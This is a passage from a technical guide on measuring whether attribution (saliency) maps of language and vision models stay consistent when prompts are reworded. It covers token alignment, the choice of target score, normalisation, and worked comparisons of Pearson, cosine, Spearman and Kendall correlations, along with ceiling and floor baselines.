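- If we add them to the active map with a score of zero, the correlation falls to 0.58. This treats the active sentence as if it contained a "was" that didn't matter.
- If we pool words into phrases, "the driver" has 0.20 against 0.21 for "by the driver", "cleaned" has 0.44 against 0.48 for "was cleaned", and "the bus" has 0.36 against 0.31. The correlation is 1.00 again, and no score is lost.

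Pooling is the best of these when the phrases are easy to identify, since "was cleaned" plays the same role as "cleaned". But it leaves few units, and three units in random order would match perfectly one time in six. Arase and colleagues note that automatic phrase alignment also depends on good parsing software, though a person can align the phrases of a short prompt by hand. A tester who drops words instead should report the share of the score that the dropped words held.

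Zaman and Belinkov use a formula that mixes two of these treatments. Taken literally, it gives zero to a reference word that has no counterpart and ignores unmatched words in the other sentence. The example scores 1.00 with the active sentence as the reference and 0.58 with the passive one. The tester therefore has to fix the reference in advance or report both directions. None of these treatments accounts for how close two linked words are in meaning, though some measures give partial credit for synonyms.

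Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on language models in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. HETA is an explainer that combines how information flows through attention to the predicted token, how sharply the target score curves around the input, and how much the prediction changes when a token is masked. The researchers rephrased sentences between active and passive voice, aligned the corresponding tokens and computed the Spearman correlation of their scores. The correlation was 0.91 for the full method and between 0.54 and 0.72 for five reduced versions.

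The comparison between versions is probably more informative than the 0.91 itself, which could change a good deal depending on how words like "was" and "by" are treated. The two maps also have to explain the same predicted word, which they may not do if a passive sentence ends differently. Stability under noise doesn't guarantee stability under rewording. The version of HETA that relied on masking without the curvature term was the steadiest when Pramanik and colleagues added small random noise to the input, but it reached only 0.70 under rephrasing.

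### Keeping the target score the same

A model first computes a raw score for every possible next token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. For a token t with logit ℓₜ,

log pₜ = ℓₜ − log Σᵥ exp(ℓᵥ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The log-probability therefore depends on the competing tokens too. If a word in the prompt raises the logits of all colours equally, it raises the logit of "red" but may barely change its log-probability.

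Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how much it matters which number a map explains. He applied integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, on 120 factual questions, and changed only that number, keeping the token, prompt and explainer the same.

| Targets compared | Spearman correlation | Top-5 overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
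| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Explaining the logit for one wording and the log-probability for the other could produce a correlation of 0.57 between the maps even if the prompts were identical, and someone could mistake this for an effect of the paraphrase. This mismatch could easily happen when the two maps come from different software or different versions of the same software.

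The two maps in the bottom row disagree even though a token's probability and log-probability always rise and fall together. With a plain gradient, both maps would rank the inputs identically, since the gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p. But integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path on which p changes, so the two targets weight the steps differently. Some of the disagreement could also be numerical error. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and Nguyen found that integrated gradients is unreliable on this design. Even with 200 steps, the scores typically missed the true change in output by 47%. The exact correlations may not carry over to other models or explainers.

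For yes/no questions, the margin log p(yes) − log p(no) avoids the problem. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sum over the vocabulary cancels, so the margin is the same whether we compute it from logits or log-probabilities.

Longer answers need a target that covers several tokens. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) adds up the log-probabilities of all the answer's tokens. For a paraphrase test, both maps should use the same answer text. If the model replies "Red" to one wording and "The bus is red" to the other, the tester can choose one answer and measure its log-probability after both prompts.

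A map also depends on which tokens may receive a score. While a model writes an answer, the words it has already written become part of its input. In Nguyen's experiments, those words received 29% of the total score, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. When he excluded the model's own words and scored only the prompt, the new ranking of prompt tokens had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the old one.

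The remaining 36% went to the chat template's formatting tokens, much of it to the marker that opens every text. These tokens are the same in both wordings, so keeping them in the comparison can make two maps look more alike than they are. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* excludes punctuation and formatting tokens to reduce noise.

### Sign, normalisation, layer and unit

A positive score usually means that a word supported the answer, and a negative score usually means that it counted against the answer. Taking absolute values hides any change of sign when the prompt is reworded. With gradient methods, signs can differ even within a single word, because the model represents each token as a long list of numbers and the method scores each number. The tester can average these scores, which lets positive and negative values cancel, or take the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm),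 which is never negative.

Zaman and Belinkov tried both the mean and the L2 norm on their translation pairs, using the same models, sentences and gradients. For the gradient multiplied by the input, the average correlation was 0.06 with the mean and 0.72 with the L2 norm. For integrated gradients, it was 0.19 with the mean and 0.61 with the L2 norm. When the explainer had already taken absolute values, the two gave almost the same result, 0.57. A published consistency score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which was used. The L2 norm isn't necessarily better, because its higher agreement comes from discarding the direction of each effect.

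Dividing every score in a map by the same positive total does not change the ranking, so it does not affect a rank correlation. It does affect comparisons of shares, and because signed scores can add up to nearly zero, it is safer to divide by the sum of absolute values. The ranking can depend on whether we add token scores into word scores before or after taking absolute values. Two tokens with scores of 0.30 and −0.25 give a word a score of 0.05 if we add them first, but 0.55 if we take absolute values first. Setting negative scores to zero also creates ties.

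The attention maps for both wordings need to come from the same layers and attention heads, combined in the same way. Chlenski and colleagues compared three ways of combining attention weights. The mean and the maximum gave fairly similar maps, with a squared correlation (r²) of 0.67 to 0.96, but attention rollout had an r² of at most 0.054 with either of them.

The choice of unit can change the conclusion of a test. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, paraphrasing lowered the turn-level F1 from 61.9 to 46.9, but the F1 for identifying the responsible stretches of text fell only from 91.4 to 88.0. Reporting only the second result would make the method look almost unaffected by rewording.

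The researchers' explanation is that rewording mainly disturbs the choice between turns and affects the search within an informative turn less. This is plausible, but the two scores measure different things. The turn score is based on matches between whole turns, and the span score is based on overlapping characters within the text that the researchers had assessed. The system also predicts turn scores separately instead of adding up its token scores. Both scores measure agreement with labelled evidence, so neither directly compares the maps for the two wordings.

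Larger units can be more stable than smaller ones. When Chlenski and colleagues compared different models' maps of the same prompts, the median r² was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for single words. It is best to choose the unit that users will act on, and to report a second if the text allows it.

### When the model is only available through an interface

Outsiders can often send prompts to a company's model but not inspect its internal states, so they can't use gradients or attention maps. They can still use occlusion if the interface returns log-probabilities. The tester records the difference in log-probability between "yes" and "no", removes one sentence, sends the prompt again and takes the change in that difference as the sentence's score. A document with 50 sentences needs 51 calls per wording, or 255 calls for five wordings. Most interfaces return log-probabilities for only the few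 most likely tokens, so the method suits questions with a small set of possible answers.

Some interfaces don't return log-probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families for this reason. A tester could instead send each prompt many times and count how often each answer appears, but this is expensive and noisy. If the model answers "yes" 90% of the time, an estimate from 100 calls has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which would hide the effect of a minor sentence.

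The alternative is to study an open model as a stand-in. Chlenski and colleagues tested this on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, using yes/no questions about short passages. Between pairs of models, the median r² was 0.718 for the margins but only 0.451 for the sentence scores from occlusion, so models agreed more about the answer than about which sentences led to it. Part of the gap arises because the correct answer shifts the margins of all good models in the same direction. The gap mostly closed when the researchers analyzed questions with "yes" and "no" as the correct answer separately.

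Stand-ins work better on some prompts than on others. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open stand-in for GPT-4o. On the one-third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer, it picked GPT-4o's most influential passage sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple method based on shared words. On the remaining prompts, it did so only 47% of the time. The stand-in's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts on which it was reliable.

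Similar attention is not good evidence that a stand-in is suitable. Chlenski and colleagues found that mean attention had a median r² of 0.904 between open models, but one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's occlusion scores. Running occlusion on both models for a sample of prompts, in every wording, and comparing the results would give better evidence. The study leaves meaning-preserving changes to future work, so it doesn't show whether a paraphrase that shifts the stand-in's map also shifts the closed model's map.

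## Computing a correlation between two maps

Once the units match, each map is a list of n scores, x₁ to xₙ for one wording and y₁ to yₙ for the other. Testers mostly reduce the two lists to a single number with one of four coefficients: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau. All four have a maximum of 1, but they can give very different values for the same maps, so a "correlation of 0.8" means little unless we know the coefficient.

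The table shows invented maps for two wordings of a question about a picture divided into eight patches. Columns A and B give each patch's percentage of the total importance, and the other columns contain steps in the calculations below. Patches 1 and 2 together have 80% of the importance in both maps.

| Patch | A | B | A − mean | B − mean | Product | Rank in A | Rank in B | Squared rank difference |
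| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 48 | 37.5 | 35.5 | 1331.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 32 | 17.5 | 19.5 | 341.25 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.5 | −4.5 | −12 | 54 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.5 | −7.5 | −11 | 82.5 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | −9.5 | −10.5 | 99.75 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | −10.5 | −9.5 | 99.75 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 5 | −11 | −7.5 | 82.5 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
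| 8 | 0.5 | 8 | −12 | −4.5 | 54 | 8 | 3 | 25 |
| Sum | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2145 | | | 70 |

### Pearson correlation and cosine similarity

Pearson correlation measures whether the units that score above average in one map also score above average in the other, and by proportionate amounts:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the mean scores, both 12.5. The products of the deviations add up to 2145, and the squared deviations add up to 2254.5 for A and 2182.5 for B. So r = 2145 / √(2254.5 × 2182.5) = 0.97.

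Subtracting the mean removes the overall level of a map, and the division removes its scale, so adding 5 to every score or doubling every score leaves r unchanged. But r still depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, which gives large scores a lot of influence. In the example, patches 1 and 2 account for 78% of the 2145.

Statisticians often see this influence as a weakness. Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019), in *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity*, used the same coefficients to compare word embeddings and warned that a single outlier can hide the underlying association. With GloVe embeddings, which contain extreme values, rank correlations did significantly better on three of nine word-similarity tests and tied on the rest. With two other kinds of embedding, rank correlations never did significantly better. In a saliency map, however, the extreme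 score is often the main finding, so it may be right to let that score dominate.

Cosine similarity has the same form but does not subtract the means:

cos = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² × Σyᵢ²)

For the example this is 3395 / √(3504.5 × 3432.5) = 0.98. Cosine similarity equals Pearson correlation when both means are zero, which Zhelezniak and colleagues found to be nearly true of common word embeddings. A map whose scores are all positive has a mean above zero, so two such maps have a cosine similarity above zero even when their Pearson correlation is zero. Egghe and Leydesdorff (2009) show in *The relation between Pearson's correlation coefficient r and Salton's cosine measure* that when the correlation is zero, the cosine is ab/n, where a is the sum of the first map's scores divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, and b is the same quantity for the second map.

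ab/n is 0.36 for maps A and B, and 0.66 for the flatter maps of the red bus in the first section. In an extreme case, a picture with four patches could have scores of (26, 24, 26, 24) for one wording and (24, 26, 24, 26) for the other. The Pearson correlation is −1, but the cosine similarity is 0.997. Cosine similarity is therefore better suited to maps with positive and negative scores, in which zero means that a unit had no effect.

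### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If no two units in a map have the same score, there is a shortcut, where dᵢ is the difference between a unit's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences in the table add up to 70, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 70) / (8 × 63) = 1 − 420/504 = 0.17.

Kendall's tau looks at two units at a time. Two patches are concordant if the same one scores higher in both maps, and discordant if the order reverses. With C concordant and D discordant pairs of patches,

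τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Eight patches form 28 pairs. The 13 pairs that include patch 1 or patch 2 are concordant. The 15 pairs among the other six patches are discordant, because map B ranks those patches in reverse order. So τ = (13 − 15)/28 = −0.07. Without ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs in the same order, which is 46% here.

Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau both ignore the level and scale of the scores and the sizes of the gaps between them, so a lead of 50 to 30 counts the same as a lead of 0.6 to 0.5. They differ in how much they fall when the order changes. If two neighbouring patches out of eight swap places, Spearman's rho falls from 1 to 0.98 and Kendall's tau to 0.93. If the top patch drops to last place and the others each move up one, Spearman's rho falls to 0.33 and Kendall's tau only to 0.50. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*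 (2026) uses Kendall's tau for the stability of individual explanations, because it is more sensitive to local swaps, and Spearman's rho for overall trends. The paper ranks features by the absolute size of their scores.

### The same maps under all four coefficients

It helps to calculate the same coefficients for the bus maps from the first section.

| Coefficient | Maps A and B | Bus maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
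| Pearson | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Cosine | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Spearman | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Kendall | −0.07 | 0.64 |

Maps A and B are the more similar pair by Pearson and cosine, but the bus maps are more similar by Spearman and Kendall. The results differ because Pearson and cosine measure whether the scores have similar relative sizes, while Spearman and Kendall measure whether the units are in a similar order, including the units that hardly matter.

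*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) gives a similar example, which compares two explanations with a known correct one. The first has a perfect Spearman correlation with the correct explanation and the second has a negative one, yet the second has the higher cosine similarity. The paper suggests that cosine similarity may suit text and images and that rank correlation may suit tabular data, but it leaves the best choice open.

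| Coefficient | What leaves it unchanged | What it depends on | Maps it suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pearson | Adding a constant to a map, or multiplying it by a positive number | Relative sizes of the gaps between scores | Maps in which the sizes of the scores are meaningful |
| Cosine | Multiplying a map by a positive number | Relative sizes of the scores, measured from zero | Signed maps in which zero means no effect |
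| Spearman | Any change that keeps the order | How many places each unit moves | Maps with scores on different or arbitrary scales |
| Kendall | Any change that keeps the order | How many pairs of units change order | Short maps, when small swaps matter |

None of the four coefficients accounts for where a patch is in the image. A coefficient can fall as far when the highest score moves to a neighbouring patch as when that score moves to the opposite corner. For this reason, *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* uses rank correlations only for tabular data and compares image maps by structural similarity, which compares small neighbourhoods of two images.

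### Ties and constant maps

Ties are common when many units have a score of zero. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity need no adjustment for them. For Spearman's rho, each tied unit gets the average of the ranks that the tied units occupy, and the shortcut formula no longer works.

The error can be large when many scores are tied. Suppose there are eight patches, and one map gives all its weight to patch 1 while the other gives all its weight to patch 2. In each map, the seven patches with a score of zero share places 2 to 8, so each has rank 5. The squared rank differences add up to 32, and the shortcut gives 0.62, which looks like fair agreement even though the maps highlight different patches. The correct calculation, the Pearson correlation of the ranks, gives −0.14. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* uses the shortcut formula with averaged ranks, which causes little error if ties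 are rare.

For Kendall's tau, the usual correction for ties is tau-b, the default in SciPy, a widely used Python library:

τ_b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U))

P and Q are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs of units, T is the number of pairs tied only in the first map, and U is the number tied only in the second. Pairs tied in both maps do not count. In the example with one highlighted patch in each map, Q = 1 and T = U = 6, so tau-b is −1/7, or −0.14 again.

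Shared zeros can also raise the rank correlations. Suppose the picture behind maps A and B had a blank border of eight extra patches, and both maps scored every border patch zero. Cosine similarity would stay at 0.98 and Pearson correlation at 0.97, but Spearman's rho would rise from 0.17 to 0.88 and tau-b from −0.07 to 0.67, even though the order of the original patches hadn't changed. The tester should leave out padding and blank borders before computing a rank correlation, or at least treat them the same way for every picture. Cosine similarity never changes when both maps gain zeros, and Egghe and Leydesdorff describe an earlier dispute in which critics preferred it to Pearson correlation for this reason.

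If every unit in one map has the same score, the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations are undefined because their formulas divide zero by zero. Cosine similarity is undefined only if every score in a map is zero. Software usually returns a missing value in these cases, and a later step may drop it without warning, so the report should state how many pairs had no defined correlation.

### From one pair to a whole test

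A test usually includes many items, each made up of a question and its picture or document, with the question worded in several ways. K wordings of an item give K(K − 1)/2 pairs of maps, so 5 wordings give 10 pairs and 10 wordings give 45. If the model's answer changes between wordings, only the answer-preserving pairs remain, in which both wordings get the same answer. For example, if the model answers "yes" to three of five wordings and "no" to the other two, the "yes" wordings give 3 pairs and the "no" wordings give 1, so 4 of the 10 pairs remain.

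Some studies compare each paraphrase's map only with the original prompt's map. This saves little computation, since most of it goes into producing the maps, and it can hide large differences between paraphrases. Two maps that each have a Pearson correlation of 0.7 with the original map can have any correlation with each other from −0.02 to 1.

The tester should average the correlations within each item, then average the item means. Otherwise, items with more pairs count for more. Suppose one item keeps all 10 pairs, with a mean correlation of 0.9, and another keeps a single pair, with a correlation of 0.3. The average over all 11 pairs is 0.85, but the average over the two items is 0.60. Items lose pairs when the model changes its answer, so the first figure mostly reflects the easier item.

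The mean also needs a measure of spread. If four of an item's five maps correlate at 0.9 with each other and the fifth correlates at 0.2 with each of them, the mean over the 10 pairs is 0.62. Ten pairs that all correlate at 0.62 give the same mean but suggest a different problem. In the first case a single wording is responsible, and someone should read it. The range of item averages and the lowest correlation in each item are therefore worth reporting. The lowest correlation tends to fall as the number of wordings grows, because there are more pairs to choose from, so a fair comparison of two models needs the same number of pairs per item.

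Researchers often average correlations using Fisher's z-transformation. They convert each correlation r to ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), take the mean, and convert the result back. This gives high correlations more weight. For correlations of 0.95 and 0.35, the ordinary mean is 0.65 and the Fisher mean is 0.80. The method fails when a correlation is exactly 1, which happens easily with rank correlations of short prompts. The ordinary mean is easier to interpret, but researchers should state which mean they use.

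The pairs within an item are not independent, because each map appears in K − 1 of them. Brain-imaging researchers have the same problem when they compare the brain activity of people who watch the same film or hear the same story. In *Inter-Subject Correlation in fMRI*, 37 people gave 666 pairwise correlations, and the dependence between them complicated statistical inference. A paraphrase test with 100 items and 10 pairs per item has 1,000 correlations but only 100 separate questions. One reasonable way to get a confidence interval is to repeatedly draw whole items at random with replacement and recompute the average each time.

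### Why pooling all the units gives a different number

A single correlation over the scores of all units from all items mixes two things: whether the units within an item keep their relative importance, and whether some items have higher scores than others overall.

Suppose a test has two questions, each with three words that receive raw gradient scores. For the first question, the scores are (1, 2, 3) with one wording and (3, 2, 1) with the other. For the second, they are (11, 12, 13) and (13, 12, 11). The Pearson correlation is −1 for both questions because rewording reverses the order of the scores. If we pool all six words, the correlation is 0.95, because the second question has much higher scores than the first in both wordings.

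Pooling can also hide perfect agreement. If the two maps' scores are (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) for the first question, and (11, 12, 13) and (1, 2, 3) for the second, each question has a correlation of 1 but the pooled correlation is −0.95. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which an association reverses direction when groups are combined. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, argue that it is more common than people think. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, discuss the same problem in studies that measure each person several times, and recommend plotting each person's data separately.

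Making every map add up to 1 solves the problem only if all the items have the same number of units. Otherwise the average score is 0.33 in a three-word prompt and 0.03 in a thirty-word prompt, for every wording, so the pooled correlation partly reflects prompt length.

### Comparing each map with the mean map

Another method is to average the maps and correlate each one with the average, instead of comparing every pair. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025) proposed this in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, for retrained models instead of paraphrases. They trained 200 copies of CamemBERT, a French language model, to tell news reports from opinion articles. The copies differed only in the random seed, which affects, for example, the order of the training examples. They kept 100 copies whose accuracy did not differ significantly and made a map of the same text for each. Correlating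 each map with the average takes 100 correlations per text, while comparing every pair would take 4,950.

A map should not be part of the mean it is compared with. If five maps are unrelated and vary by similar amounts, each still has a correlation of about 0.45 with the mean of all five, because that mean includes the map itself. Bogaert and colleagues avoid this by computing the mean from 90% of the maps and comparing it with the other 10%, then repeating this until they have tested every map. With only a few wordings, it is better to leave out one map at a time, as *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert, 2026) does.

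The method can work for paraphrases if every map has the same units, such as the patches of a fixed photograph. If the words of the question also receive scores, the tester must first align every wording with a single reference. With five wordings, the method requires 5 correlations instead of 10, which is a trivial reduction.

Correlations with the mean are also higher than correlations between pairs, as *The “Narratives” fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension* notes for brain recordings, because averaging cancels some of the noise. If every pair of maps has a correlation of r and the maps vary by similar amounts, the correlation of one map with the mean of m others is

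r√m / √(1 + (m − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, this gives 0.63 for five maps and 0.70 for a hundred. A published figure of this kind therefore cannot be compared with a pairwise correlation, or with a figure from a test that used a different number of wordings.

Bogaert and colleagues point out that the correlation is still perfect if one map's scores are all higher than another's by the same amount. This matters little for maps that add up to the same total, since they can't differ by a constant. A more serious limitation for paraphrases is that the mean can hide clusters. Suppose three wordings give one map and three others give an unrelated map. Each map then has a correlation of 0.55 with the mean of the other five, which looks like moderate noise. Pairwise correlations would reveal the two groups, with values of 1 within each group and 0 between them. *Heritability of movie-evoked brain activity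 and connectivity* uses pairwise comparison for a similar reason, because averaging discards meaningful information.

Bogaert and colleagues also describe averaging the resulting correlations as a heuristic that needs careful interpretation. They use Fisher's transformation to compute a confidence interval for the average, which narrows as the number of maps grows. With five wordings, the interval would rest on only five correlations, all from overlapping sets of maps, so it would be a rough guide at best.

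The results of Loncour and colleagues are a reason for caution even when the correlation is calculated correctly. They trained models to separate ten-word sentences containing the name "John" from sentences with a random word in its place. The sentences without "John" contain no word that marks their class, yet their maps correlated at around 0.7 with the mean map. The scores tended to be highest at the start and end of the sentence and around the replaced word, so the models' maps may have agreed partly because of word position.

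### Cosine and Spearman on language-model maps

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* compares cosine similarity with Spearman correlation on a large set of language-model maps, though not maps for paraphrases. Two Llama models answered multiple-choice questions and then wrote five explanations of each answer. The researchers made one map of the question for the answer and one for each explanation, and measured how similar each explanation's map was to the answer's map.

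Spearman correlation spread the five explanations much further apart than cosine similarity did. For Llama 3.1 8B with LIME on a set of common-sense questions, the average Spearman correlation was 0.05 for the worst explanation of each answer and 0.32 for the best, while the corresponding cosine similarities were 0.077 and 0.087. With integrated gradients, Spearman correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.49 and cosine similarity from 0.014 to 0.020. The paper describes Spearman correlations as consistently higher than cosine similarities, but its results include exceptions. For the same model with LIME, the mean cosine similarity was higher on both sets of science questions, for example 0.16 against 0.11 on the harder set.

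The researchers conclude that Spearman correlation is better at telling good explanations from bad ones. A wide spread in scores is weak evidence for this, because a noisy measure would also produce a large gap between the best and worst of five explanations. Their training experiment is more convincing. They used Spearman correlation to pick the best and worst explanation of each answer, then trained the model to prefer the best. On new common-sense questions, the mean Spearman correlation for Llama 3.1 8B with LIME rose from 0.18 to 0.21, and the mean cosine similarity, which was not used in training, rose from 0.081 to 0.097. A measure that was pure noise could hardly have had that effect, so Spearman correlation does carry useful information about these maps. But the researchers did not also train on cosine similarity, so the experiment can't show which measure carries more.

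## Deciding whether a correlation is high or low

The range of correlations that a test on saliency maps can produce depends on the explainer, the units and the data. For this reason, the labels that statistics textbooks often use, such as strong for 0.7 and weak for 0.3, don't apply to saliency maps.

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, show how much the top of that range can vary. They used six image networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated pictures. They kept each network fixed except for a small final part, which they trained ten times with different random seeds and different splits of the data, and then compared the ten explanation maps for each picture. With Grad-CAM, an explainer that weights the features in a late layer by their gradients, the mean correlation was 0.99 for four networks,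 0.85 for a fifth and 0.78 for the sixth, DenseNet161. With LIME, the six means ran from 0.76 to 0.88. So a Grad-CAM correlation of 0.85 would be poor for the first four networks, but higher than the mean between DenseNet161's own retrained versions. The correlation also varied from picture to picture, with a standard deviation of 0.20 for DenseNet161.

Judging whether the correlation between explanation maps for two wordings is high or low requires two reference values. The ceiling is the similarity between maps when nothing relevant has changed, and the floor is the similarity between maps that should have nothing in common. Both must use the same pictures or documents, explainer, units and coefficient as the paraphrase comparison.

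### Building the ceiling

If the explainer uses random sampling, the tester runs the same prompt again with a new random seed and correlates the two maps. A paraphrase is unlikely to produce a higher correlation than this rerun of the identical prompt.

Reruns can differ a lot. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied models that make predictions from tables of data. To estimate how much a feature matters, SHAP replaces its value with values from a sample of other rows, called the background. The researchers drew five different backgrounds of 100 rows each and kept the model and input the same. In one case, a model gave a loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. The top three features were loan size, existing credits and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in another.

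That applicant was an extreme case. With the same type of model, two runs ranked different features first in 4.4% of comparisons on that dataset, 5.9% on a diabetes dataset and 42.9% on a larger credit dataset. A tester therefore can't use a ceiling measured on someone else's data. On the larger credit dataset, feature rankings could differ more between runs for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many features there had small, similar scores, so a little noise was enough to reorder them.

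Reducing this noise before comparing wordings helps, because a low ceiling leaves little room to detect an effect. On the larger credit dataset, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows cut the share of run pairs with different top-three features from 49% to 19%. But a more stable explainer can still be worse. Replacing the random rows with cluster centres removed most of the variation between runs. For a decision tree on the same dataset, however, the top three features then differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random rows. The cluster centres describe a different background, so SHAP was consistently estimating a different quantity.

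If the tester uses the same seed for both wordings of a question about a picture, the explainer may hide the same patches in both runs, and the two maps will then share some of their sampling error. They could then correlate better than two reruns with different seeds, which would put the result above the ceiling. Using a new seed for every map avoids this. The tester should also check that repeating a seed reproduces the map, since Hwang and colleagues found that the seed setting in Kernel SHAP, a common version of SHAP, did not control all the randomness.

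One wording may also give noisier maps than the other. If reruns correlate at r₁ for the first wording and r₂ for the second, the ceiling for the pair is roughly

√(r₁ × r₂)

With reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.60, the maximum expected correlation is 0.73. Re Depaolini and Hasson use the same formula to work out the best a network could do at predicting people's ratings. The reliability was 0.67 for the ratings and 0.91 for the best networks' predictions, so even a perfect match between the underlying values would give a correlation of only about 0.78. The formula is for Pearson correlations and assumes that the noise in the two maps is independent.

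Gradients and attention involve no sampling, so rerunning the same prompt gives a correlation of 1.00, or very nearly. This ceiling is of little use because it doesn't account for how much the map changes for trivial reasons. A better ceiling comes from changing only the punctuation, for example by deleting the question mark from "What colour is the bus?" If the maps with and without the question mark correlate at 0.95, a correlation of 0.94 for a paraphrase is about as high as can be expected.

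A ceiling measured with punctuation edits reflects more than explainer noise, because the model itself may respond to the punctuation. A model that is overly sensitive to a missing question mark will have a low ceiling, which makes its paraphrase results look better by comparison. The report should therefore give the ceiling itself and the edits used to measure it. Averaging over several edits is safer than relying on one.

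### Building the floor

For an image-question model, the most useful floor is usually the correlation between the map for the original question, such as "What colour is the bus?", and the map for an unrelated question about the same picture, such as "Is the sky cloudy?" This controls for features that all maps of the picture share, such as a large object that scores highly whatever the question, a blank border, or a single dominant unit. The unrelated question has to concern a different part of the picture, since a map for "Is the bus full?" should also highlight the bus. Abhinandan and colleagues got identical maps for two unrelated questions, which puts the floor at 1.00, so no paraphrase could exceed it.

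Shuffling one map's scores at random among its patches gives a much weaker floor. It controls only for the values of the scores in the two maps, not for where they are. The average over all possible shuffles is zero for Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations, but for cosine similarity it equals the quantity ab/n from the previous section, which is 0.66 for the two bus maps. Their cosine similarity of 0.95 is therefore less impressive than it would be if that average were zero.

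A third floor comes from a model with randomised weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to test whether explainers depend on what a model has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input, and compared each new map with the original. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps evidently came mostly from the picture and the network's architecture, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

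When the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation for integrated gradients fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. It stayed high when the researchers used absolute values, and the outline of the bird in one photograph was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. Integrated gradients multiplies a gradient term by the input, so the picture's structure remains even when the gradients are meaningless. A tester who takes absolute values should therefore expect a higher baseline correlation.

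The floor also differs between coefficients. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeated the procedure on a vision transformer, using the absolute values of the correlations. Randomising the final layer lowered the rank correlation more than the Pearson correlation, and further randomisation changed neither much.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise two objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that affect how to read this floor. First, noise lowers it. An explainer that produced random scores would show no similarity before and after randomisation, so it would pass the test perfectly without explaining anything. Second, randomising only the top layers leaves part of the explanation intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map will give the lake a low score before and after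 randomisation. This effect kept the similarity well above zero in their experiments, especially with absolute values.

Binder and colleagues argued against using the test to rank explainers, but the second objection also applies to floors. A floor from a partly randomised model still contains some of what the model learned. To control for the picture and the architecture alone, the tester has to randomise all the weights. For a paraphrase test, it also makes sense to run both wordings through the same randomised model and correlate the two maps. If they correlate at 0.8, a correlation of 0.8 from the trained model is no evidence that training contributed to the agreement.

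### Baselines from simulation

Hwang and colleagues simulated their reference values. For rankings, they used the Mallows model to generate two disturbed copies of a central order of the features. The probability of a copy with s pairs of features in the wrong order is proportional to qˢ, where q is between 0 and 1, so a larger q means more disorder. They tried values of q from 0.3 to 0.5, calculated the average distance between the two copies for each value, and used the lowest average as the threshold. Any pair of SHAP runs further apart than that counted as exceeding the baseline.

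Both copies in this baseline come from the same central order, so it represents a certain amount of noise around a shared ranking and isn't a floor in the sense used here. The researchers chose q = 0.4 partly because it roughly matched the variation they observed, so the baseline can't show independently whether that variation is acceptable.

For the top three features, the simulated baseline has no effect on the results. The distance between two lists is 1 minus the number of features they share divided by the number of distinct features across both. If the lists differ by one feature, they share two out of four, so the smallest possible non-zero distance is 0.5. The threshold for the first credit dataset was 0.298, and Hwang and colleagues note that the threshold was always below the smallest non-zero distance in their main experiments. Any difference between the lists therefore exceeds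 the baseline. The percentages are still informative, but they only measure how often the lists differed.

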